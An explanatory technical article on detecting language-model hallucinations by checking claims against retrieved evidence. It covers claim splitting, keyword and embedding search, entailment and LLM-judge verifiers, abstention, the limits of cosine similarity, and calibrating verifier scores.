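# Detecting hallucinations with retrieved evidence and a verifier that can abstain

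## How a claim is checked against retrieved text

A retrieval-grounded hallucination detector checks a language model's answer against a collection of documents, called the corpus. It splits the answer into claims, which are single checkable statements, and searches the corpus for passages relevant to each one. These passages are called evidence, whether or not they are true. A second model, the verifier, then judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

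*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word hallucination to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true. They also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor contradicts. When people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, the word spread to fluent text that is false. Here, a hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact although it is false or not supported by the documents it should be based on.

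That definition combines two standards: faithfulness, which is agreement with the given documents, and factual truth, which is agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the document dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is true but unfaithful. Repeating 2001 would be faithful but false. Liu and colleagues add a case in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering probably would not. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, the reference source used to judge a claim true, false or unknown, and deciding in advance which source takes priority when sources conflict.

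A detector that compares an answer with retrieved documents measures faithfulness, which is whether the answer matches those documents. Anyone who has the documents can check this, but judging whether the answer is true requires an outside authority, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes in its review of definitions. How well faithfulness approximates truth depends on the documents.

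Much of the demand for such checks comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and the language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this lowers the rate of invented content without removing it, and that the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source. Some detectors check the answer against the passages the model already had, while others run a new search for every claim.

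In an invented example, a company runs an assistant that uses its personnel documents to answer questions. An employee asks about holidays, and the answer includes the claim that staff may carry over ten days of leave.

### Splitting the answer

The detector first splits the answer into claims. Often a language model does this, with instructions to make each claim understandable on its own. Splitting the text mechanically takes less compute. The detector sold by the company Deepchecks, described in *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025), cuts answers into pieces of at most 60 tokens (the word fragments that models read), then uses a small classifier to discard greetings, titles and other text that contains no claims.

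Most extracted claims follow from the answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated its source and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four extraction methods, all using GPT-4o (a 2024 model), and found that 89% to 99% of the claims followed from the source.

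Omissions are the larger worry, because no later step can flag a false statement that the splitter left out. VeriScore, the method with the highest figure in that comparison, picked up only 56% of the checkable pieces of information in the sentences it processed. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, picked up 88%.

Claims also lose context when they are separated from the original text. "They will update the policy next year" is useless as a search query without knowing who, which policy and which year. Sometimes the missing context is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search may find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the detector will then flag a correct sentence.

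There is no ideal size for a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Splitting this statement into small claims separates the year and the exclusion from the number, but if it is kept whole, one wrong year makes the entire statement fail. On short claims with the evidence already supplied, the paper's verifier did best without splitting, scoring 86.2 on F1 (a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms), against 81.1 to 85.9 for three splitting methods. However, that test favours whole claims because it involves no long answers and no search. In the repair experiment of Mulakkayala and colleagues, one claim combined an arrest date that was not in the source with a possible prison term that was. The verifier scored the whole claim at 0.00, and deleting it would have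 removed the supported prison term as well.

### Searching for evidence

The detector next uses each claim as a query. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight than common ones and corrects for passage length. It works well for names and numbers but poorly for paraphrases. For example, a rule about "unused holiday entitlement" may share hardly any words with a claim about carrying over leave.

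Embeddings are meant to close that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar lists. The encoder that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used for their searches produces 768 numbers per text. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of a claim and a passage, their cosine similarity is

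cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how close a passage is to a claim in topic and wording, so a passage can score high without supporting the claim.

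Many systems run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the rankings, because neither method is best for every kind of claim. Pavlíček and colleagues add 1/(60 + rank) to a passage's score for each list it appears on, then sort the passages by total score. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested several systems on four datasets. On scientific claims, the best system with embedding search recovered 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, against 22% for a keyword method. On real-world claims checked against web pages, the keyword method did better, with 13% against under 8% for the two systems that use embeddings.

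Embedding search also has a limit that better training does not remove. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show that the number of dimensions in an embedding restricts how many different sets of documents a search can return as its top results. They also built a test from very simple queries, and the leading embedding models of the time failed it.

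Some claims can only be checked by combining several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues construct the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, the search must retrieve passages stating that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single query may well miss it.

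### Scoring the claim

The verifier receives the claim together with its evidence. One kind of verifier is a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, and the model outputs a probability for each relation. These models are often small. The first version of the Deepchecks detector could process only 512 tokens at a time, which is one reason it had to select passages for each claim.

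The alternative is to use a general language model as a judge, by prompting it with the claim and the passages and asking for a verdict. Mulakkayala and colleagues turn the reply into a score by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No":

P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score runs from 0 to 1 but is not yet calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of claims with that score are supported.

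On RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts of RAG answers, the verifier flagged 1,035 of 1,206 hallucinated claims with the score cut-off at 0.50, a detection rate of 86%. It also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 other claims, a false-alarm rate of 27%. A failed search cannot explain those false alarms, because the verifier read the full source each time. Some of them are probably real hallucinations that the first annotators missed. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth answers raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865.

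Verifiers are often too strict. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, includes a manual inspection of 150 errors on claims that the reviewed paper could settle. In 83 of these, the verifier had the right passage but did not label the claim supported because some fine detail, such as an exact count, did not appear there word for word. In another 54, the verifier never received the supporting passage.

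Researchers disagree about whether retrieval or judging causes more errors. Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck, because replacing retrieved passages with the correct evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models by 14 to 22 percentage points. Pavlíček and colleagues find nearly the opposite when the corpus is tiny. In their test, one search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settles, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. When they checked the same claims against the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The findings are consistent if the size and difficulty of the corpus determine which step fails. A detector that searches one staff handbook should then fail mainly at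 judging the evidence, while retrieval failures should be much more common when a detector searches the web.

### The labels and the decision

Most verifiers label a claim as supported, contradicted or not enough information. The scheme goes back to *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. One group of annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping a name. Annotators then labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo and recorded the sentences that justified a decision. They had to ask themselves whether those sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true". Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because sources other than Wikipedia could matter.

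The FEVER annotation guidelines strictly limited the use of outside knowledge. For example, annotators were advised to label the claim that Shakira is Canadian NotEnoughInfo if the evidence only described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Later datasets have kept FEVER's three labels (Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo), sometimes adding a fourth for conflicting evidence.

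FEVER's annotators labeled a claim "not enough information" when no amount of Wikipedia text could settle it. A working detector assigns this label when the few passages it retrieved do not settle the claim, though the corpus may still hold the answer. The difference matters because the search can miss evidence. Of 961 errors that Thorne and colleagues sampled from their own early system, 58% were cases where the search had found no correct evidence.

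In the last step, the detector acts on the claim's label. It passes supported claims and flags contradicted ones. When the label is "not enough information", the action depends on how complete the passages are. If they are the whole authoritative record, the lack of support is itself a fault, and the detector should flag the claim as unsupported. If the search may have missed something, the detector should abstain, giving no verdict. Conflicting passages and weak scores are also reasons to abstain.

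This step can undo correct results from earlier steps. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule then changed it to "not enough information". On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, one point below the score for always answering "refuted".

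RT4CHART, a detector built by Yu and colleagues, shows these steps together, but it checks claims only against the passages supplied to the answering model and never abstains. It labels each claim Entailed, Contradicted or Baseless, and counts any claim not labelled Entailed as a hallucination, even if it is true. In their worked example, the source is a short policy under which free trials last 14 days, only new users who have verified their identity qualify, and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. Among the answer's five claims, those that the policy applies to all users and that verification is unnecessary are Contradicted, the 14-day length is Entailed, and priority email support, which the policy never mentions, is Baseless.

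The fifth claim, that verified new users can get one seven-day extension, shows why RT4CHART checks the source twice. It first reads the source in small overlapping windows. No window holds all the sentences that the claim needs, so RT4CHART labels the claim Baseless in every window. It then reads the full text, combines the sentences, and corrects the label to Entailed. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if even one claim is bad. On the 408 re-annotated answers, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as judge, it caught 72% of the hallucinated answers, and 84.5% of its flags were right. A single prompt to the same model, without splitting, did almost as well at flagging whole answers (F1 of 73 against 78) but was far worse at locating the faulty words (8 against 40). Splitting therefore helps most when someone has to find and correct the error.

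Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an error when the source text contains the same error. The leave example shows why. Suppose the search for the claim that staff may carry over ten days of leave has one of these five results:

| What the search returns | Right verdict | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| The current handbook, with a limit of ten days | Supported | Pass |
| The current handbook, with a limit of five days | Contradicted | Flag |
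| Only a rule that requests must be in writing | Not enough information | Abstain |
| No passage that mentions leave | Not enough information | Abstain |
| A superseded handbook, with a limit of ten days, although the rule is now five | Contradicted by the rule in force | Flag |

A system like RT4CHART would flag the claim in the two cases where the passages lack enough information, because it treats the passages as the whole record. A detector that searches a larger corpus has reason to abstain in both. A person following up would look for the limit that belongs beside the rule on written requests in one case, and ask whether the corpus covers leave at all in the other.

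With the superseded handbook, the verifier has no such warning. The old passage may read exactly as a current ten-day rule would, in which case it is just as similar to the claim and gets the same score. A passage supports a claim if a careful reader who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Anyone who accepts the old handbook must accept ten days, so the passage gives misleading support. Unless it carries a date or some other sign of its age, the verifier will return "supported", and the employee will get a false answer with a citation.

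## Why a similar passage may not support the claim

The search has already computed a similarity for each passage, so it is tempting to let that number decide the verdict too. The detector would flag a claim whenever its cosine with the best passage fell below a fixed cut-off. Developers already ship software that compares texts this way. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code at eleven places where a keyword survey suggested such a rule and found one at nine of them, with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95. An evaluator in the LlamaIndex toolkit, for example, accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8. (Using a cut-off only to decide whether a search has failed is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

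### Similarity and support

Cosine similarity stays the same when two texts are swapped, so it cannot show which one supports the other. Suppose a handbook states that full-time staff may carry over ten days of leave if they ask by 1 December. This supports the claim that some staff may carry over leave, but that claim alone gives no reason to believe in the ten-day allowance or the December deadline.

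Similarity works better when the question is symmetric, such as whether two answers agree. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) tests for hallucinations by comparing a model's answers with each other, because invented answers tend to vary. Embedding similarity could replace NLI in this comparison without loss. The method's average AUROC was 0.793 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

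A low cosine similarity usually means that a passage is about something other than the claim, not that it contradicts the claim. Two texts can conflict only if they are about the same thing. For example, a five-day limit contradicts a ten-day limit only if both apply to the same staff and the same type of leave, and two such rules will normally have a high cosine similarity.

Much of this comes from how encoders learn. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of related texts together, and Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that it treats texts as related when they share vocabulary, topic and sentence frame, whether or not they are true. If the question is which city is Australia's capital, "Sydney" and "Canberra" should have similar embeddings. A false answer about an American retirement account can get the tax treatment backwards using only the vocabulary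 of a correct answer. Errors that bring in vocabulary from another topic are easier to catch, such as an explanation of gene editing that drifts into protein folding. Marín presents the argument as a working hypothesis and does not prove that it holds for every encoder.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) deals with edits that keep nearly all the words but change who did what to whom, which noun an adjective describes, or what a negation covers. As the title states, encoders trained to distinguish such sentences generalise less well in retrieval. This is a reason to use embeddings for search and another model to judge whether a passage supports the claim.

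### Changing ten to five

The holiday claim from the previous section, "Staff may carry over ten days of leave," illustrates the problem. One handbook contains the same sentence with "five" in place of "ten", so it shares seven of the claim's eight words but contradicts it. Another handbook supports the claim with a sentence that shares only three of its words: "Up to ten days of unused holiday entitlement roll into the following year."

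Frias compared short software and clinical instructions with reversed versions and with faithful versions reworded from scratch. Word overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The reversed versions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, and the reworded versions had about 0.06. In all 180 comparisons, covering 20 instructions and nine encoder set-ups, reversing an instruction changed its embedding less than rewording it did.

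One system that Frias audited had a guard meant to fire when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. The guard fired only when cosine similarity fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and still had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Altered quantities were among the worst cases. The guard's AUROC on them was 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another, so it usually scored instructions with a wrong number as safer than faithful rewrites.

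Embeddings do carry some information about such changes. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder in the audited system was near chance. In ordinary text the overlap is not equal, and differences in wording are large enough to hide the signal. The tests were small, with ten pairs in each cell of the design and labels from one annotator.

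*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. On average, thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models did somewhat better than older encoders (56% against 51%). On four-digit numbers, the overall average fell to chance.

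This task is harder than the handbook case because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15. In the handbook case, it only has to distinguish "ten" from "five", and a passage containing "ten" probably has a slightly higher cosine similarity to the leave claim than the same passage with "five". But a useful cut-off would have to fall between those two scores and still accept the reworded ten-day rule, which may well score lower than both.

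A detector can instead check the numbers separately. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this because the similarity of a whole sentence stays high when one name or figure in it is wrong. If N(s) is the set of numbers in a piece of the answer and N(e) the set in its evidence, they compute

number agreement = |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

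A number check gives 0 if the claim says "ten" and the passage says "five", and 1 if both say "ten". It also gives 1 if the passage says that ten days of sick leave require a doctor's note, even though that may not support the claim, so Jia and colleagues combine it with checks on names and meaning.

### How many hallucinations similarity catches

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how this affects a RAG detector. The detector scores each response r with three methods, and a higher score means a more suspicious response. In the formulas, d is a retrieved document and φ is the encoder that turns a text into an embedding.

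Embedding distance = 1 − max over d of cos(φ(r), φ(d))

Entailment score = 1 − min over j of [max over d of P(d entails rⱼ)]

Token score = (content tokens of r whose best match in the documents has a similarity below 0.3) / (all content tokens of r)

Embedding distance uses only the document closest to the response. For the entailment score, an NLI model finds the document that most strongly entails each sentence rⱼ of the response, then keeps the result for the worst-supported sentence. The token score is the share of the response's meaningful words that have no close counterpart in the documents. Sinha averages the three with equal weights.

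For each of four datasets, Sinha then used conformal prediction, which the next section derives, to choose the threshold that should catch 95% of the hallucinated responses. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful responses that also scored above that threshold.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
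| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors in responses from six models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies written by GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

The spread of the scores explains the difference between the top two rows. On Natural Questions, hallucinated responses scored 0.493 on average with a spread of 0.02, and faithful ones scored 0.110 with a spread of 0.03. A threshold of 0.474 falls in the wide gap between the two groups. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302, with spreads of 0.14 and 0.12, so the gap between the averages is about a quarter of the spread within each group.

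To catch 95% of the HaluEval hallucinations, the threshold has to be so low that nearly all the faithful responses score above it too. If both groups followed bell curves with these averages and spreads, the threshold would be about 0.10 and the false-alarm rate about 95%. Sinha's threshold was 0.060, and every faithful response scored above it. Even with the target lowered to 80% of hallucinations, the detector flagged 90% of faithful responses. Flagging 80% of all responses at random would catch the same share of hallucinations on average but flag only 80% of faithful responses.

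The false alarm rate on HaluEval was still 100% with a better encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and at least 98% with each of the three scores on its own.

The WikiBio figure is the least certain. About 92% of its 238 texts contain hallucinations, which leaves roughly 19 faithful ones for estimating a false-alarm rate. The RAGTruth estimate comes from 65 faithful responses and has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94%.

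### Testing the conclusion

Sinha concludes that reasoning can detect plausible hallucinations but embeddings cannot. The evidence for reasoning comes from GPT-4o mini, which, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of faithful responses on HaluEval. But it also caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so comparing its 7% with the 100% above is unfair to embeddings. Sinha estimates that at a 67% detection rate the embedding method would still flag about 78% of faithful responses, so most of the gap remains.

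It is less clear whether reasoning explains the gap, because the prompt told the judge to reply with a single word, "faithful" or "hallucination", so it wrote out no reasoning. The gap may arise because a judge reads the document and the response together, while an encoder processes each alone. But Sinha also tried a reranker, a model that reads both together to rate relevance, and it produced 99% false alarms. The decision a model has learned to make therefore seems to matter at least as much as the text it reads.

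HaluEval is also an unusual test because its procedure selects errors that similarity should miss. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, instructed ChatGPT to write plausible but false answers, though Sinha calls these hallucinations real. ChatGPT then chose between two candidates, with instructions meant to keep the one that was more plausible and closer to the right answer. In their example, U.S. Highway 60 becomes U.S. Highway 70.

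Yet other methods do well on HaluEval. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on it. The same approach reached only 0.67 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval evidently differ from the right ones in some way that a detector can learn. Length may be part of the difference, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and elsewhere.

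Embeddings can pick up some of the difference between faithful and hallucinated answers. Marín divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source text, so a value above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. Over 10,000 HaluEval questions, the ratio averaged 1.18 for faithful answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones, with an average AUROC of 0.805 across five encoders. The 100% false-alarm rate therefore applies to Sinha's scores at a demanding detection rate, and other uses of embeddings can do better on the same data. However, Marín's ratio may respond to length or style more than to support. The 88% false-alarm rate on RAGTruth, whose errors occurred naturally, is stronger evidence against relying on similarity.

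### Entailment is a different test

Sinha says all three scores fail because they measure similarity. That explanation fits embedding distance and the token score. But NLI models learn to judge entailment, which is directional and can depend on a single word, so the entailment score's failure needs another explanation.

The formula's design may explain some of the false alarms. Many HaluEval answers are bare phrases such as "Labour Party", which assert nothing without the question, and the formula leaves the question out. It also judges a response by its worst sentence alone, so one awkward sentence can get a faithful response flagged. And because it tests each document separately, it misses support spread over several. Sinha separately tested a different combination of NLI models, which reduced false alarms to 57%.

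Results from other tests of models trained to check support vary widely. *MuninAI* (2026) applied MiniCheck, a model with under a billion parameters that decides whether a passage backs a statement, claim by claim. When validated on 120 RAGTruth responses, it had an AUROC of 0.950 for question answering but 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) also tested MiniCheck on RAGTruth question answering, where it caught 38% of the hallucinated answers, with an F1 of 31. The samples differ, and F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Still, a gap this wide suggests that how a system splits the text and sets its threshold matters as much as which checker it uses.

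Entailment is the right relation to test, but small models test it unreliably. *SIRIN* (2026) compares judges on all three RAGTruth tasks. Its small DeBERTa classifier, even after training for the task, had an AUROC of 0.82 on question answering, 0.63 on summaries and 0.49 on texts written from data tables. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with similar training reached 0.92 to 0.94 on all three, and GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.82 to 0.89 without task-specific training. When Frias replaced cosine similarity with an NLI model, the AUROC was 0.83 on one set of instructions but fell to 0.53 on instructions from a separate writing session.

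A low entailment score also doesn't show whether the evidence contradicts a claim or is irrelevant to it. In an example from Yang and Huang, the premise "I am a dog" gives "I am a cat" a score of 0.023 and "You are a cat" a score of 0.022, although it contradicts the first and has no bearing on the second. A detector that has to distinguish "contradicted" from "not enough information" must use the NLI model's separate probability of contradiction.

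### Evidence from newer models

RAGTruth's responses come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are all several generations old. Sinha predicts that similarity will become less useful as models improve, because their errors will sound more plausible. The RAGTruth results do not show this trend, since the false alarm rate was 86% to 89% for all three model families.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared about 128,000 model answers with reference descriptions. Answers that showed real knowledge of the subject had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference, and the others averaged 0.80. The scores of the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. For example, an invented biography of a computer scientist resembles the true one if it names the right subfield.

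Newer models also add unsupported claims, even when given the source. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) instructed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise clinical trials using only the trial record. One annotator rated 51 outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). Avoidance of unsupported claims scored lowest, at 1.55.

A language-model judge may also fail to separate supported responses from hallucinated ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness metric, to 20 hand-labelled responses, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Every response received less than a full score, including the five that the author considered clean, and no threshold separated the two groups. The study's own judge, which used a different prompt, matched the author's labels on 19 of the 20. Claude Sonnet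 5.5, used as the judge instead, found many more added claims in the same responses. Such differences in strictness matter when interpreting the 7% false-alarm rate of Sinha's judge, which also missed a third of hallucinations, because a lenient judge raises few false alarms but misses many hallucinations.

### Support spread over several passages

A verifier that reads one passage at a time may flag a correct claim when the support for it is spread across several passages. Suppose a handbook says that staff may carry over two working weeks of leave, and its glossary says that a working week is five days. Neither passage alone supports the claim that staff may carry over ten days, so the verifier may flag it.

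Yang and Huang show the effect with the claim that the capital of CountryA is CityA. The claim gets an entailment score of 0.030 from the premise "CityA is a capital city" and 0.117 from "CityA is a city of CountryA". When one premise contains both sentences, the score rises to 0.632.

Testing every combination of passages soon takes a lot of computation, since even 20 passages form 190 pairs. Yang and Huang use embeddings to choose which passages to join. Their system cuts the documents into chunks, embeds them, and links any two chunks whose distance is at most the average. It then finds the shortest path between every pair of chunks and counts how many paths use each link. Starting with the most used link, it merges the chunks at either end, as long as the merged text stays within 1,024 tokens. An NLI model scores each merged group against the sentence "The answer to [question] is: [answer]".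 The system weights these scores by each group's relevance, adds them up, and accepts the answer if the total exceeds 0.4.

One of their questions concerns the earlier role of the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian, and the answer is "Captain". No single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the club's manager and a former captain, so the best score from separate passages was 0.115. Merging the passages raised the score to 0.842.

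To test this at scale, Yang and Huang built a benchmark of questions that each require exactly two documents. In its hard version, the false answers combine correct facts in the wrong way. HHEM, a checker with 60 million parameters, was right 52.5% of the time on its own, barely better than guessing, and 82.4% inside the new system. Six of the seven checkers improved, by 7 to 30 percentage points. TrueTeacher, with 11 billion parameters, slipped from 81.1% to 80.2%. Yang and Huang think it did not improve because a model of that size can already combine evidence across a long text. Removing only the merging step from the full system lowered its accuracy from 82.7% to 63.1%, so better cutting and weighting do not explain the whole gain.

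The abstract overstates the system's advantage. It claims a lead of over 30 percentage points over every other model below a billion parameters, but the paper's results include a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering and reaches 67.4%, about 15 points behind. Also, as in HaluEval, a language model was instructed to write the false answers. On RAGTruth's texts written from data tables, the system's F1 was 41, well below the 78 it would score by flagging every response.

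Joining passages can also make a claim look supported when it is not, as in the CityA example. The two CityA sentences do not prove the claim, yet the score is 0.632, well above the system's cut-off of 0.4. Munich, for instance, is a capital city (of Bavaria) and is in Germany, but it is not the capital of Germany.

A system that joins passages by similarity can miss ones that need to be read together. For example, a glossary entry that defines a working week has little in common with a rule about leave, so the system may never join them.

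## Turning verifier scores into probabilities

In the CityA example, an NLI model gave the claim a score of 0.632 once both sentences were in one premise. This score can be read as a 63% probability of support only if the evidence supports about 63% of claims with similar scores. A verifier whose scores match frequencies in this way is calibrated.

Few verifiers produce raw scores that are calibrated. Mulakkayala and colleagues say that their score, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", is not a calibrated probability. Its calculation doesn't account for how often the model is right. With some labelled examples, a developer can convert such scores into probabilities, or choose a threshold that catches a set share of hallucinations.

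### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts labelled claims into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that are supported, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) × |average score in b − share supported in b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and n is the total, so large bins count for more. An invented verifier has scored 100 claims:

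| Score | Claims | Average score | Supported claims | Share supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 40 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.7 | 40 | 0.95 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.14. The verifier's scores are too low for claims at the bottom of the range and too high for claims at the top.

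Mulakkayala and colleagues report how many claims fell below each of several cut-offs, which is enough to build most of this kind of table for a real verifier. The table covers 6,921 claims from RAGTruth answers. A claim counts as supported if the annotators marked no part of it as hallucinated.

| Score for support | Claims | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 2,050 | 1,098 | 54% |
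| 0.10 to 0.50 | 534 | 451 | 84% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 731 | 668 | 91% |
| 0.90 and above | 3,606 | 3,498 | 97% |

More than half of the claims with scores under 0.10 were supported. Their average score must be below 0.10, so the gap between that average and the share supported is at least 0.44. The same calculation across all four rows gives an ECE of at least 0.16. Labeling errors probably explain some of this gap, since annotators missed many hallucinations in RAGTruth. The claims also come from answers that another detector had flagged, so the shares of supported claims would be different for ordinary answers.

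The same verifier ranks claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881. The claim with the higher score is usually better supported, even though the scores are far from the true frequencies. A verifier can also be well calibrated but rank claims badly. About 83% of the claims in the table were supported, so a verifier that gave every claim a score of 0.83 would have an ECE of almost zero but would be useless for finding hallucinations. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. The NLI method ranked answers better but had an ECE of 0.368.

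### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for a type of classifier called a support vector machine, corrects scores with a curve that has only two adjustable numbers. *EviGen* (2026), which checks the reasoning steps in clinical explanations, applies it to a verifier's score s in this form:

p = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

The logit of s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps it back. The number a spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, while b shifts them all up or down. Fitting chooses the a and b that make the labels of a set of examples most probable. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, a raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.51, 0.30 becomes 0.75, and 0.95 stays at 0.95. The verifier in the second table needs roughly this correction. *EviGen* reports an ECE of 0.028 after Platt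 scaling.

A simpler method, temperature scaling, keeps b at zero. It can make scores more or less extreme, but a score below 0.5 stays below 0.5, so it could not correct the scores of a verifier whose lowest-scoring claims are supported more than half the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on small models that were asked to state their confidence in words or numbers. For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a set of science questions, the ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling.

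Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Suppose a developer sorts claims by score into four equal groups, and finds that 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of them are supported. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both the average, 45%. The result is a staircase with steps at 20%, 45% and 90%. (The actual procedure starts from single claims instead of groups, and merges neighbours until no step goes down.)

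Isotonic regression's staircase can follow any rising pattern, but it needs more data than Platt scaling's two parameters do, and it can merge different scores into one level. In *Provable Limits*, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and sometimes to one. A threshold can only go between levels, so a developer has few places to set it. Platt scaling kept every level in all 22 combinations of model and task.

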